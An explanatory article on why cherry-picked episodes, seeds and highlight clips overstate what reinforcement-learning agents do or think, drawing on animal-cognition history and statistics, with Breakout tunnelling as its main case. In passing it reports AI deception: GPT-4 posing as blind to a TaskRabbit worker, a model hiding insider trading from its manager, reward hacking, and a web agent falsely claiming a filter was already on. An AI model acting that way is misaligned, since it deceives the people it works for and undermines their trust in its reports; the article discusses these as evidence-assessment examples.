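# Cherry-picked episodes and highlight videos as evidence of what reinforcement-learning agents think

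## Episodes, seeds and what a chosen clip can show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Such programs play board games and video games, steer simulated robots and work through mathematics problems in text. Their developers often present them in papers, blog posts and videos with a highlight clip, which is all or part of a recorded run, chosen because it is striking. The text beside the clip may credit the program with foresight, an insight, or knowledge that it has succeeded. In a well-known early case, a program playing the video game Breakout seemed to have discovered that tunnelling through the wall of bricks was a good strategy.

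Cherry-picking means showing the cases that favour a conclusion and leaving out the rest. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because most runs are dull to watch and a video has room for only a few. But what a clip can support depends on the set of runs it was chosen from, and in reinforcement learning that set is usually very large.

### How an agent comes to act

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is whatever it acts on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the loop between them. The agent feeds its internal state to its policy, the trained rule, usually a neural network, that picks its next action. The environment sends back a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. In a video game, the observation might be the picture on the screen and the action a push of the joystick. The environment also issues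 a reward, a number that rates the action in the state where the agent took it, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

An episode is one complete run of the agent on a task. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), a study of heating and cooling controls for buildings, defines it as the sequence of interactions from an initial state to a terminal state. In a video game, an episode is one game. Researchers also call it a rollout, particularly when they mean the record of the episode.

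Training involves a good deal of chance. The network starts from random values, and the agent's early actions are partly random. A number called the seed fixes this randomness, so a different seed gives a different trained agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, that differed only in their seeds. The paper splits the runs into two groups of five and averages each group. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Researchers also save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, during each training run, and an early checkpoint may act quite unlike a late one.

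Even a single checkpoint can act differently from one episode to the next. A policy often gives probabilities rather than one fixed choice, as *A hybrid learning agent for episodic learning tasks with unknown target distance* (2024) explains in its background section, and the environment's response is generally probabilistic too. If the policy gives "left" a probability of 70 per cent and "right" 30 per cent, the agent will sometimes go right. It then receives different observations than it would have after going left, and the rest of the episode can be entirely different.

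In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured how much agents' scores vary. They trained agents on five Atari games with three common algorithms, using ten seeds for each combination, and had every trained agent play 100 episodes. The scores varied widely even though the team did not repeat actions at random, as researchers often do to make these games less predictable. With one algorithm, the Breakout scores covered nearly the whole range that the game's first level allows. In Q*bert, agents trained with another algorithm tended to finish either low or high, so they rarely scored near their average of about 2,425 points.

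### Where selection comes in

Before a clip reaches a viewer, somebody has chosen at six points.

- The seed. A team that trains ten agents may film the best one. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions that several known codebases included routines for finding the best seed, and the HalfCheetah experimenters complained of papers that reported only their top few runs. A winner can also be untypical of its own recipe: *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found top-scoring seeds among settings whose median result was poor. Luck runs the other way too. In *Toybox* (2019), a set of rebuilt Atari games for controlled tests, one seed gave a Breakout agent whose average score stayed below 2 in every trial.
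- The checkpoint. A habit may appear halfway through training and be gone by the end, in which case the film shows something the finished agent no longer does.
- The task. Many agents train on a whole range of levels or problems, and a clip comes from one of them. It may come from a probe task, which researchers build by hand to test one suspected ability.
- The episode. On the evidence of the Atari scores, the best game and the median game of the same agent can look like the work of two different players.
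- The seconds. An episode may run for many minutes and the clip for ten seconds, and a string of failed attempts just before the success falls outside the frame.
- The caption. The same movement can go out as "turns back" or as "changes its mind", and only the wording makes it a claim about thought.

A story about GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, shows what a cut can remove. In the popular version, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, and pretended to be a blind person. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that retellings tend to omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and also did the browsing, which the model could not do.

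Ten seeds with twenty checkpoints each, on fifty tasks, at a hundred episodes per task, make a million episodes, and even a rare accident is likely to appear in at least one of them. The search is also biased. Clary and colleagues warn that whoever selects agents by their highest score will tend to pick the most erratic ones, which may not be the best on average. An editor who looks for the most impressive episode is selecting in much the same way.

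### Four claims that one clip may have to carry

In an invented example, a laboratory trains a simulated robot arm to put a cup in a drawer and shut it. In a twelve-second clip, the arm puts the cup in, shuts the drawer, reopens it, holds its camera over the cup for a moment, and shuts the drawer again. The clip is captioned "It double-checks its work." The footage is genuine and unedited.

A viewer could take the clip as evidence that the behaviour is possible for this agent, that it is frequent, or that it is robust to a change in conditions. The caption goes further and attributes the movement to a mental process, in which the agent checks its own success.

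Suppose the laboratory goes through all 5,000 of its recorded episodes and finds that the arm reopened the drawer in four, a base rate of 0.08 per cent. The engineers move the handle by two centimetres and run another 5,000 episodes, and the arm never reopens the drawer. Then they try an intervention test, which changes the situation to see whether the agent acts as the supposed ability predicts. In an episode where the drawer does reopen, they take the cup out through the back while the drawer is shut. An agent that was checking for the cup should react when it is missing, but the arm holds its camera over the empty drawer and shuts it. When the engineers look more closely at the four original episodes, they find that the gripper caught on the handle each time as it pulled away.

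The arm could equally well reopen the drawer in 4,500 of 5,000 episodes, do so with any handle, and fetch another cup when the first has gone. Either case could have produced the same twelve-second clip, so viewers cannot tell from it which is true. The clip proves only that this policy can produce the movement in this environment. Even a description of that movement should not say "double-checks", because the clip shows only a drawer opening and shutting.

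Counting episodes would show how often the behaviour occurs, but not what mental process, if any, lies behind it. If the gripper caught on the handle in every episode, the base rate would be 100 per cent even though the agent never checked its work. Conversely, an agent might really check its work in only one episode in a thousand.

If the question is whether the arm can ever hit a bystander, one genuine clip of it doing so is enough. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, draw a related distinction between capability, what a system is able to do, and propensity, what it tends to do. They quote with approval the caveat in a report on a language model that traded shares on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The report described its single example as an existence proof and made no claim about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield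 and colleagues add that such caveats do not stop later writers from citing the work as firmer evidence than it is.

### Lost dogs and clever dogs

Students of animal minds faced the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. George Romanes's *Animal Intelligence*, first published in 1882, consisted largely of long quotations from other people, according to its catalogue entry at Darwin Online. Romanes, a naturalist who had borrowed Darwin's notes on behaviour, wanted to find the upper limit of intelligence in each kind of animal. He first considered accepting only observers known to be competent, but the most remarkable stories came from unknown observers, so he accepted their stories under three rules. A named person had to vouch for the story. If that person was unknown and the claim was important, the circumstances had to leave little room for faulty observation. He also looked for similar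 reports from independent observers.

These are sensible precautions against stories that never happened, but none of them addresses how often other animals failed at the same thing. A man looking for an upper limit has little reason to ask about that.

In *Animal Intelligence*, an 1898 monograph that shares its title with Romanes's book, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike complained that most books on the subject praised animals and contained no psychology. "Dogs get lost hundreds of times and no one ever notices it," he wrote, but when one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story spreads. Similarly, he said, thousands of cats sit and yowl at closed doors, but the one that claws at the doorknob gets into the books as the representative of all cats. Thorndike granted that a reliable observer can establish that something happens, but not, from one case, that it will happen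 throughout the species or every time with the same animal. In reinforcement learning, the species corresponds to all the agents that a training method produces from different seeds, and the same animal corresponds to one trained agent over many episodes.

To remedy this, he put hungry cats, dogs and chicks in boxes that they could open by a simple act, such as pulling a loop of cord, and timed every escape. He used several animals per box, all new to the mechanism. When an animal failed to get out after enough trials, he recorded a complete failure, whereas the collected stories did not record failures.

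The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan worried about how people explain behaviour they have seen only once. His fox terrier, Tony, could let himself out by putting his head under the latch of the garden gate and lifting it. Morgan wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that anyone who saw this once might well suppose the dog understood how the latch worked. But Morgan had watched the habit form. Tony had first put his head between the railings here and there to look at the road, and had lifted the latch by chance. He then needed nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to learn to go straight to the right gap. A film of only the last outing would have looked like evidence of insight, because it would have left out the earlier outings in which Tony slowly dropped the moves that did not work.

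Such cases led to the rule now known as Morgan's canon, which says that one should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental process if a process lower on the scale of mental development can fairly explain it. Morgan did not justify the rule by simplicity, since "the dog reasoned it out" is often the simpler explanation. He added that the canon does not exclude the higher process when there is independent evidence that the animal has it. Philosophers still dispute how good a guide the rule is. Applied to the robot arm, it means only that someone should check whether the gripper caught on the handle before anyone writes that the arm "double-checks".

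In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes sign language, and the chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Summerfield and colleagues recount how the field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The full videos showed that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

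A more recent case resembles a highlight clip. Fayet and colleagues published two sightings of puffins with sticks, one on an eleven-second video, as evidence of tool use in a seabird. They described a bird picking up a stick and scratching its chest with it. Auersperg and colleagues watched the same video and thought the stick had touched the bird's plumage by accident. Neither description compared the movement with ordinary puffin behaviour. Sándor and Miklósi (2020), in *How to Report Anecdotal Observations?*, compared the clip frame by frame with other films of puffins scratching, preening or shaking their heads. They judged that it looked most like a head-shake by a bird that happened to be holding a stick. They asked anyone reporting a rare behaviour to also estimate how often similar movements occur anyway.

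Anecdotes can record rare behaviour that Thorndike's boxes would have missed. Deception is the obvious example, because a monkey that gives false alarms every day will soon fool nobody. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, describe a baboon under attack that suddenly stood and scanned the horizon as if a predator had appeared; its pursuer stopped to look, and the chase ended. A researcher may see such behaviour once or twice in a career and feel too embarrassed to publish it, so Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and collected 75 records, which they sorted into thirteen types of deception. Byrne and Whiten (1992), in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, used an enlarged catalogue to compare groups of primates. After adjusting for how much observers had studied each group, they found disproportionately high levels of deception in baboons and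 especially in chimpanzees.

The collectors thought an anecdote could hint at a wider pattern and be a reason to investigate, but that no single observation could settle a hypothesis, since it might be a coincidence. They also admitted that their questionnaire tended to bring in positive cases. In one report, a female baboon groomed a male who had meat, supposedly to get at it. Whiten and Byrne wanted to know how often she groomed him anyway. Coincidence is a poor explanation if the chance of her grooming him in any given minute was one in a thousand, but a good one if she groomed him most of the day. To find out, observers have to record grooming that isn't deceptive as well, and decide beforehand what they will write down. Bates and Byrne (2007) added that only immediate notes by scientists who know the species and the individuals should count, and that even then a single record is ambiguous.

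Field primatologists had to wait for a deception to happen in front of them, but a reinforcement-learning team can rerun a saved policy at any time. Clary and colleagues observe that a team can see the full spread of an agent's scores by running it for more episodes, which takes far less compute than training more agents on new seeds.

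## How choosing episodes inflates the apparent frequency of a behaviour

Every extra episode also gives an editor another chance to find something striking. How likely the search is to succeed depends on the behaviour's base rate, p, and on the number of episodes the editor goes through, n. A single episode lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p. If the episodes are independent of one another, all n of them lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one example is

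1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an agent shows some behaviour in 1 per cent of its episodes. A viewer who watches one episode will probably miss it, but an editor with 500 recordings has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If the behaviour occurs in only one episode per thousand, the editor has a 39 per cent chance with 500 recordings and a 99.3 per cent chance with 5,000.

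### How far a clip should move a viewer

Bayes' rule shows how much a clip should change a viewer's mind. The viewer starts with some odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Here, the first hypothesis is that the agent shows the behaviour in 50 per cent of its episodes, and the second is that it does so in only 1 per cent.

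If a behaviour occurs in either 50 per cent or 1 per cent of episodes, a single randomly drawn episode that contains it favours the higher rate by 50 to 1. A viewer who thought the two rates equally likely should now be 98 per cent confident in the higher one. If an editor searched 500 episodes for the clip, the ratio is almost exactly 1, because the search would almost certainly have succeeded at either rate. The same viewer's confidence should rise only from 50 per cent to 50.2. Even a much shorter search removes most of the clip's value as evidence.

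| Episodes searched | Chance of an example if the rate is 1% | Chance of an example if the rate is 50% | Odds in favour of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 99.9% | 10 to 1 |
| 50 | 39.5% | nearly 100% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 63.4% | nearly 100% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 500 | 99.3% | nearly 100% | 1.007 to 1 |

Viewers rarely know how an editor chose a clip. Suppose a viewer is 90 per cent sure that a clip is a random draw, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the editor searched 500 episodes for it. If the behaviour occurs in 50 per cent of episodes, the probability of seeing such a clip is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1.00, or 0.55. If it occurs in 1 per cent, the probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.993, or about 0.108. The ratio of these probabilities is about 5 to 1, compared with 50 to 1 for a clip known to be random, so even a slight suspicion of selection should remove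 most of the clip's weight as evidence.

Showing several chosen clips adds little evidence that a behaviour is common. If three episodes drawn at random all contain the behaviour, they favour a rate of 50 per cent over a rate of 1 per cent by 125,000 to 1. But even at the 1 per cent rate, 500 episodes contain five examples on average and have an 88 per cent chance of containing at least three, so an editor can usually find three clips to show at either rate.

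A clip found by searching is still evidence against very low rates. If the behaviour occurred in one episode per 100,000, a search of 500 episodes would find it only about 0.5 per cent of the time. At a rate of 1 per cent, the same search would be about 200 times as likely to succeed. But a viewer who does not know whether the editor searched 500 episodes or five million can rule out little besides a rate of zero.

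### A thousand episodes from ten agents

This arithmetic treats episodes as independent, but episodes from the same trained agent tend to be similar. Suppose a team trains ten agents on ten seeds, records 100 episodes of each, and finds the behaviour in 100 of the 1,000 episodes, a pooled rate of 10 per cent. Every agent could be showing the behaviour in about a tenth of its episodes, or two agents could be showing it in half of theirs while the other eight never do. In the second case, the training method usually fails to produce the behaviour at all.

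Statisticians describe the difference with the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that comes from differences between groups, which here are seeds. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 10 per cent, the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If two agents are at 50 per cent and eight at zero, the first two are 0.4 above the average and the rest are 0.1 below it. The variance between seeds is therefore (2 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.01) / 10, or 0.04, and the intraclass correlation is 0.04 / 0.09, or about 0.44. If every agent had the same rate, the correlation would be zero.

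The design effect measures the resulting loss of information. With m episodes per seed, it equals 1 + (m − 1) × the intraclass correlation. In the example, it is 1 + 99 × 0.44, or about 45, so the 1,000 episodes are only as informative about the training method as 22 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the seeds would calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the base rate of about 8 to 12 per cent. With 22 effective episodes, the interval is about 3 to 29 per cent.

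Recording more episodes of the same ten agents barely helps. At 1,000 episodes each, the effective number rises only from 22.2 to 22.5. If the team instead spread its original 1,000 episodes over 100 seeds, with ten episodes each, the design effect would fall to 5 and the effective number would rise to 200. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies language models trained on the verdicts of automated judges, applies the same reasoning. It treats a policy's answers to different test prompts as repeated measurements of one policy, and counts only a new seed as a repeat of the training.

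When a behaviour appears only in agents trained from some random seeds, the number of seeds also affects whether an editor can find it. If one seed in five produces the behaviour, a team that trains a single agent has an 80 per cent chance of never seeing it, however many episodes it records. If the team trains ten agents from different seeds, the chance that at least one shows the behaviour is 89 per cent, and that agent alone will provide plenty of footage.

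In the Atari experiments by Clary and colleagues, individual agents' Q*bert scores split into a low group and a high group. In Space Invaders, a similar split appeared when the team pooled all the agents' scores, which means that the seeds differed. A reader can't tell from a pooled histogram whether the split is within agents or between them.

Successful episodes also cluster by task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, succeeded on 34.4 per cent of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard for it, the selection formula would predict at least one success in five attempts on 88 per cent of problems, and five successes out of five on fewer than 1 per cent. The measured figures were 52.9 and 15.5 per cent. The agent solved some problems nearly every time and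 others never, so a clip of one success doesn't show how often the agent solves that problem.

### When the behaviour never appears

A behaviour that appears in none of the sampled episodes may still have a base rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent episodes all lack the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So if n episodes contain no example, one can be 95 per cent confident that the base rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

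After the engineers with the robot arm moved the handle, they saw no reopened drawer in 5,000 episodes. By the rule of three, the base rate could still be as high as 0.06 per cent, which is not far below the 0.08 per cent they had measured before, or four cases in 5,000. The drop from four cases to none is also weak evidence that moving the handle mattered. If it made no difference, each of the four cases was equally likely to occur in either batch, and all four would occur in the first batch one time in sixteen.

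For a claim about a training method, n has to be the number of seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50. For an outcome that none of the 50 reaches, it gives a 95 per cent range of 0 to 7.1 per cent, close to the 6 per cent from the rule of three. Few teams can run that many seeds. With five seeds and no example, the exact upper limit is 45 per cent, so the sample can't rule out a behaviour that nearly half of all training runs would produce.

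### Picking the best of several

Choosing an agent by its results affects the numbers in a similar way to choosing episodes. Clary and colleagues explain this with the multiple comparisons procedure, an idea from work by Jensen and Cohen. Someone generates several candidates, estimates a score for each with some error, and keeps the candidate with the highest score. Part of the winner's lead is usually luck, so its score overestimates how well it will do next.

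Suppose that ten agents each have a 10 per cent chance of showing a behaviour in any episode, and a team records 100 episodes of each. On average, the highest count among the ten will be about 15. A report on that agent alone would overstate the true rate by about half, although the agent is no different from the other nine and its next 100 episodes should contain about ten examples. Clary and colleagues point out that the bias is larger when there are more candidates, when the agents are more variable, and when each agent plays fewer test episodes. Choosing by average score rather than by the single best game reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

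Selecting the best scores has distorted published comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined five algorithms that learn Atari games from two to three hours of play. Researchers usually average an agent's scores at the end of training, but some papers had reported the highest score reached during training or across several runs. The published results for an algorithm called CURL came from a similar protocol, and they made CURL look better than an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published results, and their own comparison also strongly favoured DER.

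### How many seeds researchers use

Statistical critiques of reinforcement learning concern scores, not claims about thought, but a count of some behaviour is open to the same errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), the paper with the HalfCheetah runs, suggested that researchers use power analysis to calculate how many runs an experiment needs to detect an effect of a given size. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) took up the suggestion, and noted that the earlier study and every deep reinforcement-learning paper it reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

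Researchers did few runs mainly because each one took so much computing. Agarwal and colleagues quote an estimate that five runs on each of about fifty Atari games took more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 games and found that the median score, the field's usual summary, needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. Few researchers could do that many, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended summaries that become reliable with fewer runs, reported with a range of uncertainty and a plot of the whole distribution.

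In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguished demonstrations, which show that something is possible, from scientific studies, which test hypotheses about how an algorithm behaves. Both are legitimate, but it is a mistake to read a demonstration as a study. Like Thorndike, Patterson and colleagues warned against judging a species by one animal. They first plotted the learning of one agent, which became nearly optimal in a simple maze, and then asked whether they had just been lucky. When they trained 30 agents with the same algorithm, the best and worst differed widely. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in the field, concluded that ranking algorithms reliably could take hundreds or even thousands of seeds for each algorithm and task.

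In 2026, the number of seeds researchers use depends heavily on how much computation a training run needs. Those who work with small simulated tasks can now run many. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, reports ten seeds per task in its main results, after a trial with 20. In that trial, the first three runs on two of the tasks happened to give similar results, but the next 17 did not stay within that narrow range. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks with two standard algorithms. Only about 32 per cent of the score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, 30 per cent of the runs with one algorithm, PPO, failed. The scores of the failed runs fell outside the range given by the usual summary,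 the mean plus or minus one standard deviation.

Tanaka and Mahmood complain that many papers report only the uncertainty in the average. Readers can easily mistake a narrow error bar on an average for consistent behaviour. Clary and colleagues collected Breakout scores that varied widely, yet the mean of 209.3 had a standard error of only 3.2. Adding runs shrinks the standard error towards zero without making the agents any less erratic.

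Studies of large language models still often rely on a single training run. Many of them train a model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026), a paper on this kind of training, states in its checklist that such studies rarely report error bars because of the cost, and that it doesn't either. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) used one seed per configuration because computing power and money were limited. Repeating a test of a finished model costs less than repeating its training, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that most papers on coding agents are still based on one run of the test. In their own repeated tests, an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen.

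*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, estimates how many seeds are needed to compare two methods. If scores from different seeds have a standard deviation of σ, and the true difference between the methods is Δ, each method needs roughly 16 × (σ/Δ)² seeds for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. Almost nobody runs that many, although many published gains are about 2 points.

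### Findings that changed with the run

Several papers from 2026 report what happened when their training was repeated. One of them, *RE-0* (2026), studies robot-control agents that act by writing code. On the "spill" task, the agent succeeded in 34 of 50 episodes before the extra training. After it, one training seed succeeded in all 50, while the other two each succeeded in 33. If the researchers had stopped after the perfect seed, they could have filmed any of its 50 episodes and honestly described it as typical of that agent. The variation does not discredit the method as a whole, because on another task, restacking, all three seeds improved greatly, from 4 successes to 31, 44 and 36.

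Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested whether the content of a model's written reasoning affects its decisions, which is closer to a claim about thought. They trained a language model to write out its reasoning and then decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. In one condition they cut the reasoning off halfway, and in the other they replaced it with neutral filler of matching length. If the content matters, the model should change its decision less often with half of its reasoning than with filler. Before any reinforcement learning, the decision changed in 27.7 per cent of cases with half the reasoning and in 40.3 per cent with filler, a gap of 12.6 points.

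Mendi and Bent then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct decisions, using three seeds. The gaps were +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points. Each was statistically significant on its own (for the negative one, p = 0.0015), so a team that ran only the second seed would have had seemingly strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. The p-values are correct, but each applies to only one trained model. The gap would probably persist if that model were tested on more conversations, but another training run could produce a different result. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run as the unit of evidence. When they added a reward for reliance on the reasoning, all three gaps were positive. However, the runs with the plain reward differed from each other by more than the two kinds of reward did, so the researchers did not conclude that the new reward was better.

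Selection can also hide an ability, since a single failed run may be as unrepresentative as a single success. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, studied an agent that operates websites from screenshots. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent never clicked the "Remote" filter and wrote that the filter was already on. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey had reported that further training produced the right click in 0 of 14 cases, and concluded that it could not fix the problem. When they repeated the training with five seeds and tested the agents on screens from fresh episodes, the success rates were 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 per cent.

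They withdrew the claim. Had the 14 cases been independent, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 21 per cent for the success rate, but the average over the five seeds was 53 per cent. All 14 cases came from the low end of a very wide distribution. The results of ten runs seemed to fall into two groups, one near 9 per cent and one near 80 per cent, although ten runs are too few to be sure (p = 0.07 in a test for more than one peak). Sahu and Pandey estimate that a single run has about a 30 per cent chance of failing almost completely.

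When the seed and the training data were varied separately, the seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance. On the Indeed task, the batch of training data accounted for 48 per cent, and much of the rest came from differences between runs with identical settings. One setup gave 5 per cent the first time and 86 per cent the second. Agarwal and colleagues had warned that fixing the seed does not control all the randomness in a training run, because computations on graphics processors can vary too. A team that changes only the seed and keeps the same data may therefore underestimate the variation.

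Sahu and Pandey also estimated that, in comparisons of single runs, such variation would make an improvement of 7.7 percentage points look like a decline 33 to 44 per cent of the time. That is the size of the improvement reported for one well-known method, but the estimate is based on the variation in Sahu and Pandey's own experiments, and that method's results may vary less.

Sahu and Pandey tested the agent before the extra training, giving it 20 tries to find the filter on each test screen. It clicked the right place at least once on 14 per cent of the screens, though only 1.4 per cent of its tries succeeded. If every try had independently had a 1.4 per cent chance of success, the selection formula predicts at least one hit on about 25 per cent of screens, so the hits must have been concentrated on a few screens. An editor with these recordings could have made a highlight clip of the original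 agent finding the filter, or a clip of a specially trained one missing it every time.

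## The Breakout agent said to dig tunnels

In Breakout, an Atari game from the 1970s, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. A wall of bricks six rows deep sits near the top. A brick vanishes when the ball hits it and is worth 1 point in the bottom two rows, 4 in the middle two and 7 in the top two. The full wall has 108 bricks, for a total of 432 points, and a player who clears it gets a second one. The player loses a life each time the ball gets past the paddle.

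Normally the ball comes back down after every hit. But if the player opens a gap through all six rows, the ball can get behind the wall and bounce between the ceiling and the top row, quickly knocking out bricks without the player having to do anything. Human players use this trick too. It takes some patience, because a hole brings no special reward until it goes all the way through. So when a program began to dig tunnels without being told to, it seemed to be planning ahead.

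### The claim and the video

The program was the deep Q-network, or DQN, from the London company DeepMind. Its neural network takes in the last four frames of the game and estimates the future reward that will follow each possible joystick action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reported an average Breakout score of 168, against 31 for an expert human player. It listed the agent's best single game, 225 points, in a separate, labelled row. The paper does not mention tunnels, and the three games it names as needing long-term strategy are Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where DQN was still far behind the human.

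DeepMind published a larger study, covering 49 games, in *Nature* in February 2015. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on Google's research blog, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) wrote that DQN had come up with "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" in certain games. Their example was Breakout, where it had learned to start by digging a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind. Google ran a video from the study directly below this passage. The news site TechCentral.ie reported that DQN had learned "the winning strategy" after 600 sessions.

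Kumaran and Hassabis did not say how many games contained a tunnel, although the team could have counted them in the 30 evaluation episodes that produced the scores in their chart. They also wrote that such strategies let DQN reach the maximum attainable score, which is doubtful in Breakout. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor noted in *Graying the black box* (2016) that the best agents of the time scored around 450 points, about half of what the game offers, and did badly on the second wall.

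The choice of checkpoint also affects what a video shows. According to *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), a DQN agent might average over 400 points in Breakout and then, after another large batch of training, only about 200. DeepMind dealt with this by saving the network that scored best in testing. This is a sensible way to get a good player, but any video of that network shows a checkpoint chosen for its high score.

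### Tunnels in other DQN agents

Zahavy and colleagues trained their own DQN and recorded 120,000 game states and the activity in the network's last hidden layer for each one. They then drew a map that placed states with similar activity close together, and coloured it by features of the game. One feature was whether the state had a tunnel, which they defined as at least one column clear of bricks.

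On this map, the agent's play had two stages. It first cleared a tunnel on the left side of the wall and did not leave this stage until the tunnel was open. It then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. The network's estimate of future reward rose as the tunnel deepened and was highest when the ball could get through.

Such a record is much better evidence than a clip, and it supports the report that a DQN agent can habitually dig tunnels. But it describes only one network, which dug its tunnel on the left. The map also showed a habit less likely to appear in a highlight video. When only a few bricks remained, the agent often got stuck, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern that didn't hit any of them.

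In *DQNViz*, Wang, Gou and colleagues went further and defined behaviours as patterns that a program could search for. They treated the rewards in a game as a string of digits. One pattern was 1, 1, 4, 4, 7, 7, with any number of zeros in between, which appears when the ball takes one brick from each row on its way up. Another was at least five 7s in succession, again with zeros in between, which suggests that the ball is bouncing along the top of the wall. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, lists "digging", "bouncing", "repeating" and "hesitating" among the behaviours that the tool could label.

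These rules are imperfect because, for example, the rewards don't show whether all six bricks were in the same column. But a program can apply them to every episode from every checkpoint, and two people who use them will get the same count. Wang and colleagues instead used their patterns to improve training, by making a random move whenever the agent got caught in a loop. Across ten test runs, this agent scored an average of about 4,900 points over 25,000 steps, compared with about 4,200 for an agent that moved at random 5 per cent of the time.

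A count of tunnels would need a baseline. Every hit removes a brick, so any player who keeps the ball in play long enough will eventually open a gap. A good baseline would be a simple program that always returns the ball without aiming it. If that program opened tunnels nearly as early and as often as DQN, the tunnels would be weak evidence of any strategy.

### Two meanings of "far-sighted"

Reinforcement learning is designed to make agents far-sighted, in the sense that later rewards influence what they do now. The training method multiplies future rewards by a discount factor, often 0.99, for each decision of delay, so a reward 100 decisions away still has 37 per cent of its full weight. If the ball tends to get behind the wall after a series of hits on the left, training will raise the values the network assigns to moves that send it left, whether or not the agent has any general notion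 of a tunnel.

The word can also mean that the agent recognises a gap as a way to get behind the wall and aims at it for that reason, which is closer to what people usually mean by foresight. Both kinds of agent could produce the same video of an ordinary game, which always starts with a complete wall. They should behave differently if someone changes the wall so that the most promising gap is in an unfamiliar place.

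### One brick short of a tunnel

The standard Atari emulator made this hard to test, because it runs the original game program, whose inner workings are difficult to read or change. Foley, Tosch, Clary and Jensen therefore rebuilt several games in *Toybox*, where a researcher can pause a game, alter it and let the agent carry on. In a 2018 paper they observed that Breakout agents had inspired some of the most prominent cases of people treating a program as if it were human. They turned such ideas into three written requirements:

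- The agent can quickly remove any brick that is left on its own.
- The agent can hit the ball whatever angle it starts from.
- The agent quickly opens tunnels to the roof.

The team trained two agents with the PPO algorithm on the rebuilt game and tested both. One trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points. The other trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777 of the 864 points that the two walls offer. Because the agents' choices were partly random, the team ran 30 trials for each condition. In each trial, the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play.

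For the first requirement, the team removed all the bricks except one, repeating this for each of the 108 bricks, for a total of 3,240 trials per agent. The median time to hit the last brick ranged from about 20 steps to about 400. The agent with more training hit many more of the bricks quickly, but its slowest times were no better. The team had expected the results for the left and right sides to mirror each other, but found no obvious pattern.

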